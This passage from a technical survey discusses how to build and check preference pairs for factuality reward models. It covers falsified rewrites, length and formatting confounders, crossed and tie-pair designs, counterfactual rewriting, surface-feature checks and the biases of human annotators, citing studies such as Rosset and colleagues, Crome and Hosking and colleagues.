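The loss is zero once the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one by at least the margin λ. For upvoted answers, λ grew with the ratio of the votes, but for generated pairs it was always 0.25. The required difference in score from the original was therefore the same whether an answer had one corrupted date or every claim reversed.

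Before training, people and GPT-4 compared samples of each pair type:

| Answer meant to win | Answer meant to lose | Pairs | People agreed | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-book | Closed-book | 556 | 57.4% | 71.2% |
| Open-book | Falsified | 556 | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| Closed-book | Falsified | 556 | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| Most upvoted human answer | Falsified | 556 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| Relevant evidence | Irrelevant evidence | 200 | 89.0% | 91.6% |
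| Merged | Most upvoted human answer | 249 | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| Merged | Second most upvoted | 52 | 82.7% | 87.6% |

Rosset and colleagues dropped any pair type that people endorsed less than 70% of the time. This ruled out directly comparing open-book with closed-book answers. They found that ChatGPT could often answer these questions without retrieval. A developer who assumed that retrieval improves answers would have kept tens of thousands of nearly random labels.

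The falsified answers passed validation when compared with ChatGPT's own answers, but not when compared with human ones. In 39% of cases, people preferred a ChatGPT answer with deliberate errors to the best human answer, perhaps because they liked ChatGPT's writing style. People's overall preferences may therefore be an unreliable way to validate factuality pairs.

On WebGPT's human comparisons, the small model trained on all the axioms did modestly better than always picking the longer answer. It was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 56.7%, a lead of about 250 pairs out of 17,622. The same model trained on upvotes alone scored 51.1%. A seven-billion-parameter version reached 59.9%.

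Adding the falsified pairs did little to improve ranking. The researchers measured how near the top the model placed the most upvoted answer, with 100 meaning always first. On Stack Exchange the score fell from 65.5 to 65.3, and on three Reddit forums it changed by half a point or less. Accuracy on WebGPT fell from 57.6% to 55.4%. Most of the improvement in ranking came earlier, from the relevance pairs, although the test also contained answers to related questions.

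When the reward model received the evidence along with an answer, adding falsified pairs to its training data reduced how often it preferred open-book to closed-book answers from 69.5% to 22.8%. This is probably because each falsified answer was a rewrite of an open-book one and still resembled the evidence, while the closed-book answer ranked above it didn't, so the model could lower its loss by penalising resemblance to the evidence. Adding pairs that contrasted relevant with irrelevant evidence raised the figure to 73.7%.

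### Traces of rewriting

In one published example, the question asks for the negative environmental effects of aluminium coffee pods. ChatGPT's original answer is a numbered list of six points. The falsified version is a paragraph about a third shorter, which opens with the pods' "positive environmental effects" and adds that transporting them causes air pollution, "but in a good way". A reward model could reject this version for its format, length, odd phrasing or failure to answer the question, without any factual knowledge of aluminium.

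The set-up itself leaves a second trace if a model rewrites every rejected answer but no chosen answer, because any habit of that model then predicts the label. Developers can remove much of this trace by having the same model restate the true answer without changing its facts. They can then blank out the names, dates and numbers that differ between the two versions and check whether a simple classifier can still tell which is which, since if it can, the reward model probably can too.

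*EAVer* uses a much stricter edit. Its training examples are complete records of a claim-checking run. The researchers used runs with wrong verdicts as the rejected examples and changed only the verdicts to make the chosen ones. Of the 794 pairs, 405 correct a claim wrongly marked as supported and 389 correct the opposite mistake, so always preferring the same verdict would be right only about half the time. Pairs this closely matched are easy to make when correctness depends on a single field. Changing a date in a biography is almost as simple, but falsifying an account of why a bridge collapsed usually requires changing several sentences.

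### Making sure the false claim is false

A model told to corrupt a claim won't always produce a false one. If the claim is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the model might change "Paris" to "France", which is also true. It might produce something nobody can verify, such as an opinion. If the original claim was already wrong, the model could correct it by accident. The coffee-pod answer includes the contested claim that aluminium has been linked to Alzheimer's disease. The version labelled as false leaves this claim out, so it is arguably more careful on that point.

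Rosset and colleagues call their falsified answers provably wrong, but their validation measured which answer people preferred, not whether each altered claim was false. People preferred the falsified answer to its original in 25% of comparisons. These could include cases where the change didn't make the claim false, where people missed the error, and where they noticed it but didn't mind.

Checking a pair properly requires the list of original and altered claims, which the prompt already produces. The evidence should support the original claim and contradict the altered one. A lack of support doesn't show that the altered claim is false, since the source may omit a true claim. The claims that were meant to stay the same also need checking, because the rewriting model may have dropped or changed some of them. A developer should discard or repair any pair that fails.

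### Making answers fuller or shorter

Merging two answers adds detail but doesn't necessarily raise precision. Suppose one answer has ten claims, nine of them supported, and another has ten different claims, seven of them supported. A merged answer that keeps every claim has 16 supported claims out of 20, so its precision is 80%, compared with 90% for the more precise original. The merged answer should be labeled better than that original if the label measures thoroughness, and worse if it measures accuracy.

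The merging model can also just paste the two answers together. To screen for this, Rosset and colleagues measured the share of each answer's short word sequences that reappeared in the merged answer, then added the two shares. A sum of 2 means the merged answer contains all of both answers, and a sum near 0 means it used neither. They kept merged answers with sums between 0.35 and 1.85.

Even so, the reward model seems to have learned to recognise merged answers. After training on them, it preferred the merged answer to the most upvoted one 97.4% of the time, up from 59.7%, though people agreed in only 80.3% of cases. In the larger model, replacing the fixed margin of 0.25 with margins based on GPT-4's scores lowered this preference from 99.0% to 59.0% and slightly raised accuracy on WebGPT. The researchers concluded that even large reward models can overfit to the style and length of generated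 answers.

Asking a model for a longer or shorter version of an answer controls length more directly, but it doesn't determine which version is more accurate. The model can shorten an answer by cutting padding or claims. Cutting claims makes the answer less detailed and may raise precision if the doubtful ones are cut first. The model can lengthen an answer by repeating itself, which changes only the length, or by adding claims, each of which may be wrong. For example, a longer version of a sentence about the Eiffel Tower might add its height, its architect and an invented anecdote.

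The developer has to extract the claims from both versions before choosing a label. If they contain the same claims, they are equally factual and could serve as a tie pair. If the longer version adds only supported and relevant claims, the label depends on whether the reward model is supposed to value detail. Always preferring the longer version, or always the shorter one, would build a length bias into the dataset.

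### How wrong the worse answer should be

An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is easy to label, but a reward model that learns to reject it may still accept 1887, the year construction began, as the opening date. The Bradley-Terry loss adds to the problem because it gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. A pair whose chosen answer scores 4 points higher than the rejected one has about one twenty-eighth as much effect on training as a pair with equal scores. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) makes this argument for using pairs whose rejected answer is fairly good.

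Labels are less reliable when two answers differ only slightly in factuality. If the answers have 20 claims each and differ by one supported claim, one mistake by the checker can produce a tie, and two can reverse the ranking.

Experiments on general chatbot data differ on how large the quality gap between paired answers should be. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) trained on sets of 5,000 pairs, grouped by the gap between the scores an AI judge gave the two answers. Pairs that differed by one point gave the worst results on every measure, which the paper attributes to the judge's errors. Gaps of two points and gaps of three or more did about equally well on one benchmark, and the widest did best on the other. *AIR* (2025) found that gaps of two or three points beat both narrower and wider ones, and recommends that the chosen answer score at least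 8. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues that pairs with small gaps are useful if the model is trained on them in the right way. A dataset needs few pairs like one of that paper's widest-gap examples, in which the prompt asks for the reply "OK", the better answer is "OK" and the worse one offers further help.

Yuan and colleagues ran the closest test on factuality. They sorted their biography pairs by the difference in FActScore, with gaps of up to 10 percentage points, 10 to 20, and more than 20, and trained Llama 2 on equal numbers of pairs from each group. Training on the middle group consistently gave the best results on questions unlike the training data. Adding more pairs didn't reliably help. Results on biographies and open-ended topics soon levelled off, and accuracy on short factual questions fell sharply. They suggest that FActScore measures agreement with an outside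 source, while training mostly draws out what the model already knows, so pairs with a wide gap may differ in facts the model never learned.

The biography pairs also transferred badly to other tasks. DPO raised Llama 3's precision on biographies from 86.4% to 91.9%, but its accuracy on questions with false premises fell from 82.9% to 56.0%. The researchers attribute the poor transfer to training that was too superficial to change behaviour on other topics. As evidence, they show that tuning changed Llama 2's word choices about a third as often on open-ended topics as on biographies. Superficial training may explain why gains on other topics were small, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell by 27 points.

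To remedy this, they added pairs about single facts. They split the biographies into claims, asked the model repeatedly whether each was true, and kept the claims on which it contradicted itself. They used the correct verdict as the chosen answer and the incorrect verdict as the rejected one. With 2,063 of these atomic preferences added, Llama 3's accuracy on false premises recovered to 67.3% and its average over four tests rose from 72.6% to 76.2%, still below the 78.2% it had before any training. Llama 2's average rose from 62.8% to 65.1%, compared with 58.4% before any training. Such pairs are attractive for reward models too, because short verdicts differ little in length or detail, although judging one claim is easier than scoring a page of them.

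All three studies that compared gap sizes trained policies rather than reward models, and only the one by Yuan and colleagues concerned facts. Until someone repeats the comparisons with reward models, the safest choice is probably to mix gap sizes and record the number and kind of false claims in every pair. The developer can then measure the reward model's accuracy on subtle and gross errors separately.

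| Method | Source of the label | Likely confounders | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Factuality score of each answer | Length, choice of claims, checker's errors | Recheck pairs with close scores; compare lengths |
| Reference answer against the model's own | Assumption that the model's answer is wrong | Length, wording and format of the reference | Look for an actual error in each rejected answer |
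| Stronger against weaker model | Assumed ranking of the models, or a judge | Recognisable style, detail, fluency | Try to predict labels from the models' names |
| Contrasting prompts | The prompt used | Tone, refusals, exaggerated errors, length | Check claims; match the prompts' wording |
| With and without evidence | Access to documents | Citations, borrowed phrasing, length | Confirm that the closed-book answer is less accurate |
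| Falsified rewrite | Instruction to corrupt claims | Format, odd phrasing, missing claims | Verify original and altered claims; blank them out and compare the rest |
| Merging two answers | Assumption that the merged answer is fuller | Length, style of the merging model, inherited errors | Measure overlap; recompute precision and detail level |
| Longer or shorter version | Developer's rule for valuing detail | Length by design, padding, new errors | Extract and compare the claims in both versions |

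## Pairing answers so that length and style do not predict the label

All the usual ways of generating answers change length or style along with truth, but a developer can still keep length from predicting the label by choosing which answers to pair. The most thorough way is a crossed design, with four answers to every question: true and short, true and long, false and short, and false and long.

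### Six pairs from four answers

Four answers make six pairs, and four of those pairs differ in truth:

| Pair | Label | Length of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| True short, false short | True short | Same |
| True long, false long | True long | Same |
| True long, false short | True long | Longer (agreeing pair) |
| True short, false long | True short | Shorter (conflicting pair) |
| True short, true long | Tie, or whichever the user asked for | – |
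| False short, false long | Tie, or left out | – |

With 250 questions, the top four rows give 1,000 pairs with a factuality label. In 500 of them the two answers are equally long, in 250 length and label agree, and in 250 they conflict. Choosing the longer answer is right for the agreeing pairs, wrong for the conflicting ones and impossible for the other 500. As in the earlier dataset with balanced pairs and accurate labels, the best weight on length is therefore zero, even for a model that can't tell which answers are true.

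The design also balances most features that correlate with length. Every true long answer wins both its factuality pairs and every false one loses both, so if long answers contain more examples or lists, those features appear as often in winning answers as in losing ones. Discarding pairs by length didn't achieve this on RLCD, where the scores correlated with length almost as strongly afterwards as before. But the design can't balance features that correlate with falsehood, such as traces left by a rewriter that worked only on the false answers.

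The two answers in an equal-length pair need to have nearly the same number of words. If the true answer is a few words longer in 300 of the 500 equal-length pairs, the length rule gets 550 of the 1,000 labels right. That is 55%, about the same as in WebGPT, where the reward model's scores came to track length closely. Differences of a few words would probably do less harm than the larger ones in WebGPT, but they are also easy to trim.

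Two true answers count as a tie if the longer one adds only padding. If it adds supported claims, the short answer is better when the request says "in one sentence", and the long answer is better when it says "explain in detail". A developer can include both requests with the same two answers, so that each answer is preferred once and length alone does not predict the label.

Two answers with errors should be labeled a tie only if they are equally wrong. Suppose a short answer makes three claims and a long one makes nine, and each has one false claim. Factual precision is 67% for the short answer and 89% for the long one. Labeling them a tie would be wrong, but labeling the long answer the winner would teach the reward model that true detail excuses an error. The developer can make three of the long answer's nine claims false, so that its precision is also 67%, or leave the pair out.

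With a full set of four answers per question, 1,000 factuality pairs need only 1,000 answers instead of 2,000. But the pairs cover 250 questions instead of 1,000, which is a drawback because a reward model has to learn many facts one at a time. A developer who has enough answers but needs to cover more topics can write only two answers per question and rotate through the top four rows of the table, so that a quarter of the questions supply each kind of pair. Length then does not predict the label across the dataset as a whole, although each question no longer serves as its own control.

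### Balancing pairs that already exist

Most developers start with pairs they already have. Take the earlier example of 800 agreeing and 200 conflicting pairs, with labels that always follow the facts:

| Option | Pairs afterwards | New answers needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop 600 agreeing pairs | 400 | None | 60% of the data |
| Give conflicting pairs four times the weight | 1,000, worth about 640 | None | 200 pairs supply half the signal |
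| Add 600 conflicting pairs | 1,600 | 600 to 1,200 | Writing and checking; a recognisable style |
| Keep only pairs of similar length | However many match | None | No practice at ignoring length |

The figure of 640 comes from a standard formula for weighted samples, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights: 1,600² / 4,000 = 640. Reweighting therefore wastes less data than dropping pairs. However, it adds no variety to the conflicting pairs and counts each labelling error among them four times. A large model may also memorise these pairs.

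Adding conflicting pairs is the only option in the table that increases variety. The new pairs need the same mixture of topics, writers and types of error as the old ones. If the developer makes all the new pairs by using one model to pad false answers, the reward model can learn to penalise that model's padding and still reward length everywhere else.

Matching answers by length may not remove a preference for length that the reward model already has. When two answers have the same length, any contribution of length to their scores cancels, so the pair neither raises nor lowers the weight on length. A remaining preference could then affect scores when a policy later produces answers of different lengths.

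In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tried the equivalent for formatting. They deleted every pair containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the rest. On 200 test pairs that differed only in bold text, the model chose the bold version 57.5% of the time, which they take as proof that deletion doesn't remove the bias. That result is only about two standard errors from chance, and a second deletion run in the same paper gave 49.0%. The drawbacks of deletion are clearer. It removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on a set of difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

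### Borrowing answers from other questions

A developer can also balance length without writing new text. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public sources. The chosen answer was the longer one in around 60% of the pairs. They shuffled the dataset twice, so that each prompt had its own two answers plus the four from two other prompts.

Six answers, two that belong to the prompt and four that don't, make 15 pairs. The original pair keeps its label. Six pairs contain only answers that don't belong, and these are labeled ties. In the other eight, one answer belongs and is labeled the winner. Since all the answers come from the same pool, the winner in these eight pairs is the longer answer only about half the time.

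Many of these comparisons are trivially easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary preference model on a random half of the new pairs and kept those where its predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. Adding the original data gave 2.4 million examples. They trained Gemma 2 9B on these examples to read both answers together and pick one, instead of scoring each separately.

Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons with known better answers, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The gain was largest on difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. When policies were trained with DPO on pairs that the models had ranked, the average answer shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters, and the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. Leaving out the tie pairs lowered that win rate only to 51.7%, so they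 accounted for little of the gain.

Like the random-answer pairs that Singhal and colleagues added, these new pairs teach relevance. Only the original pairs say anything about accuracy.

### Changing what should matter and tying the rest

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combined borrowed questions with deliberate changes in quality. Their method, Crome, doesn't require the developer to know in advance which shortcuts a model might use. It has four steps:

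1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments, lists the attributes that ought to decide quality, such as factuality and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one attribute. An improved version wins against its original, and a degraded one loses.
3. The developer attaches pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
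4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.

Tie pairs need their own loss. With d as the difference between the two scores, it is

loss = −½ · (log sigmoid(d) + log sigmoid(−d)).

This is the average of the losses for the two possible labels. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 0.81 at a difference of 1 and 1.55 at a difference of 3. The combined formula in the paper has one minus sign too many, and using it as printed would push tied scores apart. The researchers gave ties and ordinary preferences equal weight.

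They trained on UltraFeedback with three base models. Scoring models built on Gemma 2 9B averaged 79.1% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 83.5% with Liu and colleagues' method and 85.5% with Crome. Most of Crome's lead came from safety questions, and it did worse than Liu and colleagues' method on difficult chat questions (65.8% against 69.2%). In the version that compares two answers directly, Crome also did better than their method on 21 of 23 text changes that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions.

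Srivastava and colleagues compared several ways of making ties, including paraphrasing an answer and rewriting the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping its own style. Every version with ties did better than rewritten preferences alone. Ties that used unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, and ties with matched content gave the best results on the altered texts.

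Tied pairs built from answers to an unrelated question don't teach a reward model to separate factuality from length. Suppose a long answer gives 1889 as the Eiffel Tower's opening date, a short one gives 1925, and both are attached to a question about the boiling point of ethanol. The pair is labeled a tie even though the first answer is longer and has the correct date, so the label rewards neither length nor truth. A reward model that values length only in relevant answers fits such ties perfectly, so they can't correct that bias. The model then has to learn to separate truth from length from pairs with the right question, where an improved answer is often longer too. Pairing a padded and an unpadded answer to the original question as a tie avoids this problem.

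### Holding content or length fixed

A developer makes a counterfactual pair by rewriting an answer to change one property while trying to keep the rest fixed. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) made some pairs with similar content at different lengths and others with different content at similar lengths.

They started from the same collection of pairs as Liu and colleagues and sorted the answers into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They then sampled 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was in a longer bin than the rejected one. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 474,000 versions meant to change the length but keep the content, by adding filler, repeating sentences or summarising. It wrote another 471,000 that kept the length but changed the content, by removing details or substituting facts.

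To find length bias, researchers discarded the original labels and had a reward model built on OpenLLaMA 3B choose between the answers in each pair. When the model chose a long answer A over a short answer B, they replaced A with a version cut to B's length and had the model choose again. They counted a pair as biased if the choice reversed in more than half of such tests, and 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) met this criterion.

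The researchers used these reversals as training data, with B chosen over the shortened A. They added pairs in which an original answer was chosen over a same-length version with altered content. They then fine-tuned OpenLLaMA 3B and an existing reward model derived from it on the resulting set of 412,286 pairs.

To test the result, they selected comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, in which the preferred answer was at least two bins shorter. The existing reward model scored the shorter answer higher in 24.9% of these comparisons. Full fine-tuning raised this to 49.3%, and the model trained from scratch on the new pairs reached 50.8%.

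The preference for long answers was gone, but it is unclear what replaced it. Guessing would score 50% on this test and about 50% on the first version of RewardBench, where the two debiased models averaged 50.6% and 48.6%. The existing model's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 49.1% on easy chat comparisons and rose from 33.4% to 52.9% on safety. Kim and colleagues describe this as more balanced performance, but it could also mean that fine-tuning erased most of the model's preferences, good and bad. A lighter form of fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, did not change the length preference (24.8%).

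Two results do favor the debiased scores. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of several answers, accuracy rose from 36.4% to 46.1%. A policy trained on the debiased scores also wrote answers about half as long, and its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 7B rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. So the debiased scores seem to have given that policy some useful signal, even though little of it shows up in the benchmark.

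The labels are another weakness. If A loses to B after being shortened, the shortening may have removed something valuable, in which case A deserved its original win. The method can't distinguish this from a win due to length, because the labels come from the reward model suspected of bias, with no human or factual judgment to check them.

### Comparing the bias with what people want

A reward model's preference for one version of an answer is a bias only if people don't share it, so *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the preferences of both. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each, and tested four reward models trained on the public Skywork collection.

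For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to exaggerate one feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, because a comparison with the original would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of rewriting. This double rewriting comes from an earlier method called RATE. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

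The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked them nearly as much. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The human verdicts on length are weak evidence. After the researchers removed ties and three-way splits, 89 pairs remained, and the agreement figures imply that all three judges agreed on only about one pair in six. People didn't share the models' bias toward length, but they had no firm consensus against it.

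To repair the reward models, the researchers chose training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned the models on only 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary comparisons.

The models preferred the longer version 15.2 percentage points less often. Their disagreement with people over length fell by only 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the method may not have reduced it at all. The improvements for vagueness (22.7 points) and jargon (17.0 points) were clearer. Disagreement over lists and flattery rose slightly, but within the margin of error. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

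In these new pairs, the answer with the exaggerated feature always loses. This offsets a bias in the original data, but too much correction will make the model penalize good long answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer overcorrection as the explanation for their results on lists and flattery, which the models had not overvalued to begin with. Tie pairs and the crossed design avoid the need to guess how much correction to apply.

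### Whether a rewriter can change one property

All of these counterfactual pairs depend on a rewriter that changes the intended attribute and nothing else, but published examples suggest that rewriters often fail to do this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else. In their sample, the original sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds mentions of jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the hormone cortisol. It also weakens the original claims by saying that people "may" experience the benefits. The rewrite changed length, detail, jargon and certainty, so a reward model that scores it higher could be responding to any of them.

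Kim and colleagues' examples have similar problems. One rewrite was supposed to lengthen an answer about a singer's albums by repeating information, but it added a remark about his lasting influence. In the set that changes content but keeps length fixed, a rewrite by "elaboration" names two of his hit songs. The method treats such rewrites as worse than the original, but this one is more informative, and both songs are on the albums it names.

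The filter couldn't catch such cases. It was a classifier that predicted which of the two kinds of instruction had produced a rewrite, and it was trained on the same rewrites that it then filtered. It removed about 1% or less of each set. Length was also only loosely matched, since two answers in the bin from 204 to 377 tokens count as equally long even if one has almost twice as many tokens.

Shortening an answer can remove true claims and make the remaining ones too broad. For example, a model asked to shorten the invented sentence "Ibuprofen is safe for most adults, but people with stomach ulcers should avoid it" might write "Ibuprofen is safe for adults." An automatic checker could still find a page that calls ibuprofen safe and mark the shorter version as supported. If the developer labels the two versions as a tie, the reward model learns to score answers the same with or without their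 caveats.

Double rewriting doesn't solve this, because the two rewrites can still make different claims. Srivastava and colleagues also warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change content, which is one reason they preferred to change the question.

A developer can reduce the problem by starting from a list of claims instead of a finished answer. For the crossed design, the developer writes a list of true claims, makes a copy in which one or more are false, and has the same model turn each list into a terse answer and a wordy one. The model should keep every condition and add no claims. All four answers then come from the same process, and mistakes are easier to find because the lists show what each answer should contain. Nobody seems to have compared this method with ordinary rewriting for training reward models.

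### How few flawed pairs are enough

A developer might hope that a few bad rewrites will disappear in a large dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested how few it takes. After removing all pairs with bold text or lists, they added a small number of pairs that were identical except for the format, with the formatted answer always chosen. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the formatted version of new answers:

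| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row adds pairs for only one format. The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 pairs and 0.70% no more than about 500. Policies trained on reward models with these biases used more bold text and lists, especially when they kept generating new answers for the reward model to score during training.

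So few pairs can bias the reward model toward a format because the two answers in each pair differ only in format. Nothing else can explain the label, and every added pair pushes the model in the same direction. Removing the pairs that might have pushed it the other way made the bias even easier to introduce, so a dataset with plenty of formatting in both preferred and rejected answers may be more resistant.

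Generated factuality pairs carry the same risk. If the rewriter bolds dates whenever it writes the true version, a few hundred pairs may be enough to teach the reward model to prefer bold text. The experiment is also encouraging because it suggests that a modest number of well-made pairs can change what a reward model prefers.

### Checks before training

The cheapest check is to compare the chosen and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues did this for four collections:

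| Dataset | Source of labels | Average words, chosen / rejected | Answers with lists, chosen / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | Mixed | 167 / 140 | 15.0% / 10.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 192 / 160 | 38.8% / 31.7% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 / 239 | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 / 175 | 34.5% / 27.9% |

Length can predict the label even when chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. If the chosen answer is 10 words longer in 60 pairs and 15 words shorter in the other 40, the average difference is zero, but the rule "choose the longer answer" is right 60% of the time. A developer should therefore also count how often the chosen answer is longer, within each band of length difference and separately for each generation method. Otherwise, an excess of longer chosen answers from one method can cancel an excess of shorter ones from another in the total,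 and a reward model that can distinguish the methods can use both patterns to predict the label.

Length may be balanced while other surface features are not. To look for them together, the developer can train a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the label without reading the content. Its inputs are differences between the two answers in features such as:

- number of tokens, sentences and paragraphs
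- lists, bold text, links and exclamation marks
- digits, citations and hedging words such as "may"
- stock openings such as "Sure" or "Certainly"

All pairs from one question have to stay together, either in the classifier's training data or in its test data. If no surface feature predicts the label, accuracy on the test data should be close to 50%. With 1,000 independent test pairs, accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance, and the threshold is higher if many of the pairs share a question.

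A high score shows that a shortcut is available, and the classifier's weights suggest which one. A low score is less conclusive, because the reward model may use patterns that nobody listed. Hedging words are harder to balance. An accurate answer may hedge more because the facts are uncertain, and deleting the hedges would make it false.

The third check is to extract and verify the claims again after the last rewrite. In a crossed set, the two true answers should have no false claims, and the two false answers should contain the planted errors and no others. If the long versions add only padding, their claims should match those of the short versions, including conditions and exceptions. A person should also read a sample of the pairs in full, because a claim extractor, like a rewriter, can drop a caveat.

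Discarding the failures can undo the balance. Suppose 50 of the 250 false long answers fail the check and the developer discards only those. All 250 agreeing pairs remain, because they use the false short answers, but only 200 conflicting pairs do. The longer answer is now the preferred one in 56% of the pairs that differ in length. The developer has to repair the failed answers or drop all four answers to the question, then rerun the length count and the surface classifier on the resulting data.

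## Labels from people and AI judges

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, length still had a substantial weight after balancing because the labellers liked long answers. A developer who plants errors already knows which answer is false, but somebody has to judge answers sampled from a model. Anyone can see within seconds that an answer is fluent, confident and thorough, but checking its dates takes a search for each one, and a long answer may contain dozens of claims.

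### What annotators notice

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested what a single quality score captures. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, written by four language models or taken from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, including factual errors, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the quality score.

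Refusals lowered the overall quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it far less, though raters may care about facts and not have noticed the errors. Using separate groups to find errors and score quality also mattered, because people who had just searched for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely. A single group would have made the quality score look more sensitive to facts than it normally is.

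Even when annotators were asked directly about facts, their overall opinion of an answer seems to have influenced their judgment. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators correctly rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request.

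For a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 answers, adding hidden instructions to some prompts that asked for a cautious, assertive, simple or complex style. Crowdworkers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. Leaving out refusals, the share of answers with a factual error was:

| Style requested | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
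|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers and about twice as many in the assertive ones. The cautious answers were also shorter and had fewer claims to get wrong, so the table doesn't show that a cautious tone makes a model more accurate. If the 300 checked answers were split evenly, each figure in the last column is based on about 60 answers, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers. The gap between crowdworkers and researchers on assertive answers is much too large for the small samples to explain. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels aren't strictly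 unbiased.

The pay explains part of the gap. Annotators earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers for errors, and the median rate was above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they were supposed to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia and also check for repetition, irrelevance and other errors. Tian and colleagues cite an estimate that a professional needs about nine minutes to check the facts in one biography.

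Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness makes answers seem better or quality makes them seem more assertive. They found that Llama 2 13B, trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same rated quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

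It is harder to establish whether such labels make a trained model less truthful. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters on general human preferences, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness fell by an average of 25%. Most of the fall came from the preliminary stage, when the models learned to imitate the chosen answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what a reward model adds, although the labels had also determined which answers the models imitated.

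### When people know which answer is false

Besides missing errors, people might choose an answer they know contains one. *Fool Me, Fool Me* (Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria, 2024) tested for this in four experiments with 300 users in total. All four experiments used answers from ChatGPT 3.5, and each participant made five choices.

In one experiment, participants chose between a plain answer and the same answer with true statements in bold and underlined and false ones crossed out in grey. They preferred the plain version 60.1% of the time. When a new group had to say afterwards whether a particular sentence was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, the preference fell to 51%. These results are weak evidence that people are indifferent to truth, because both versions contained the same falsehoods and participants described the plain one as neater. The drop may only show that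 people wanted to avoid the wait.

The other two experiments are more relevant to preference labels. Participants saw a question about an event too recent for ChatGPT to know about, with one answer that admitted this and another that gave false information. The instructions explained which answer was false, but participants still chose it 69.6% of the time, and 68.25% of the time when they had to assess a sentence afterwards. The assessment probably made so little difference because it was easy for people who had been told which answer was false. Even among those who chose that answer, 85% assessed the sentence correctly.

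Participants nevertheless rated accuracy as more important than getting an answer at any cost. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues compare this to people who approve of healthy food but eat junk food. Paid workers with no use for the information may also have simply picked the response that looked more like an answer. Under either explanation, a developer who collects ordinary preferences on such pairs would teach the reward model to penalise honest admissions of ignorance.

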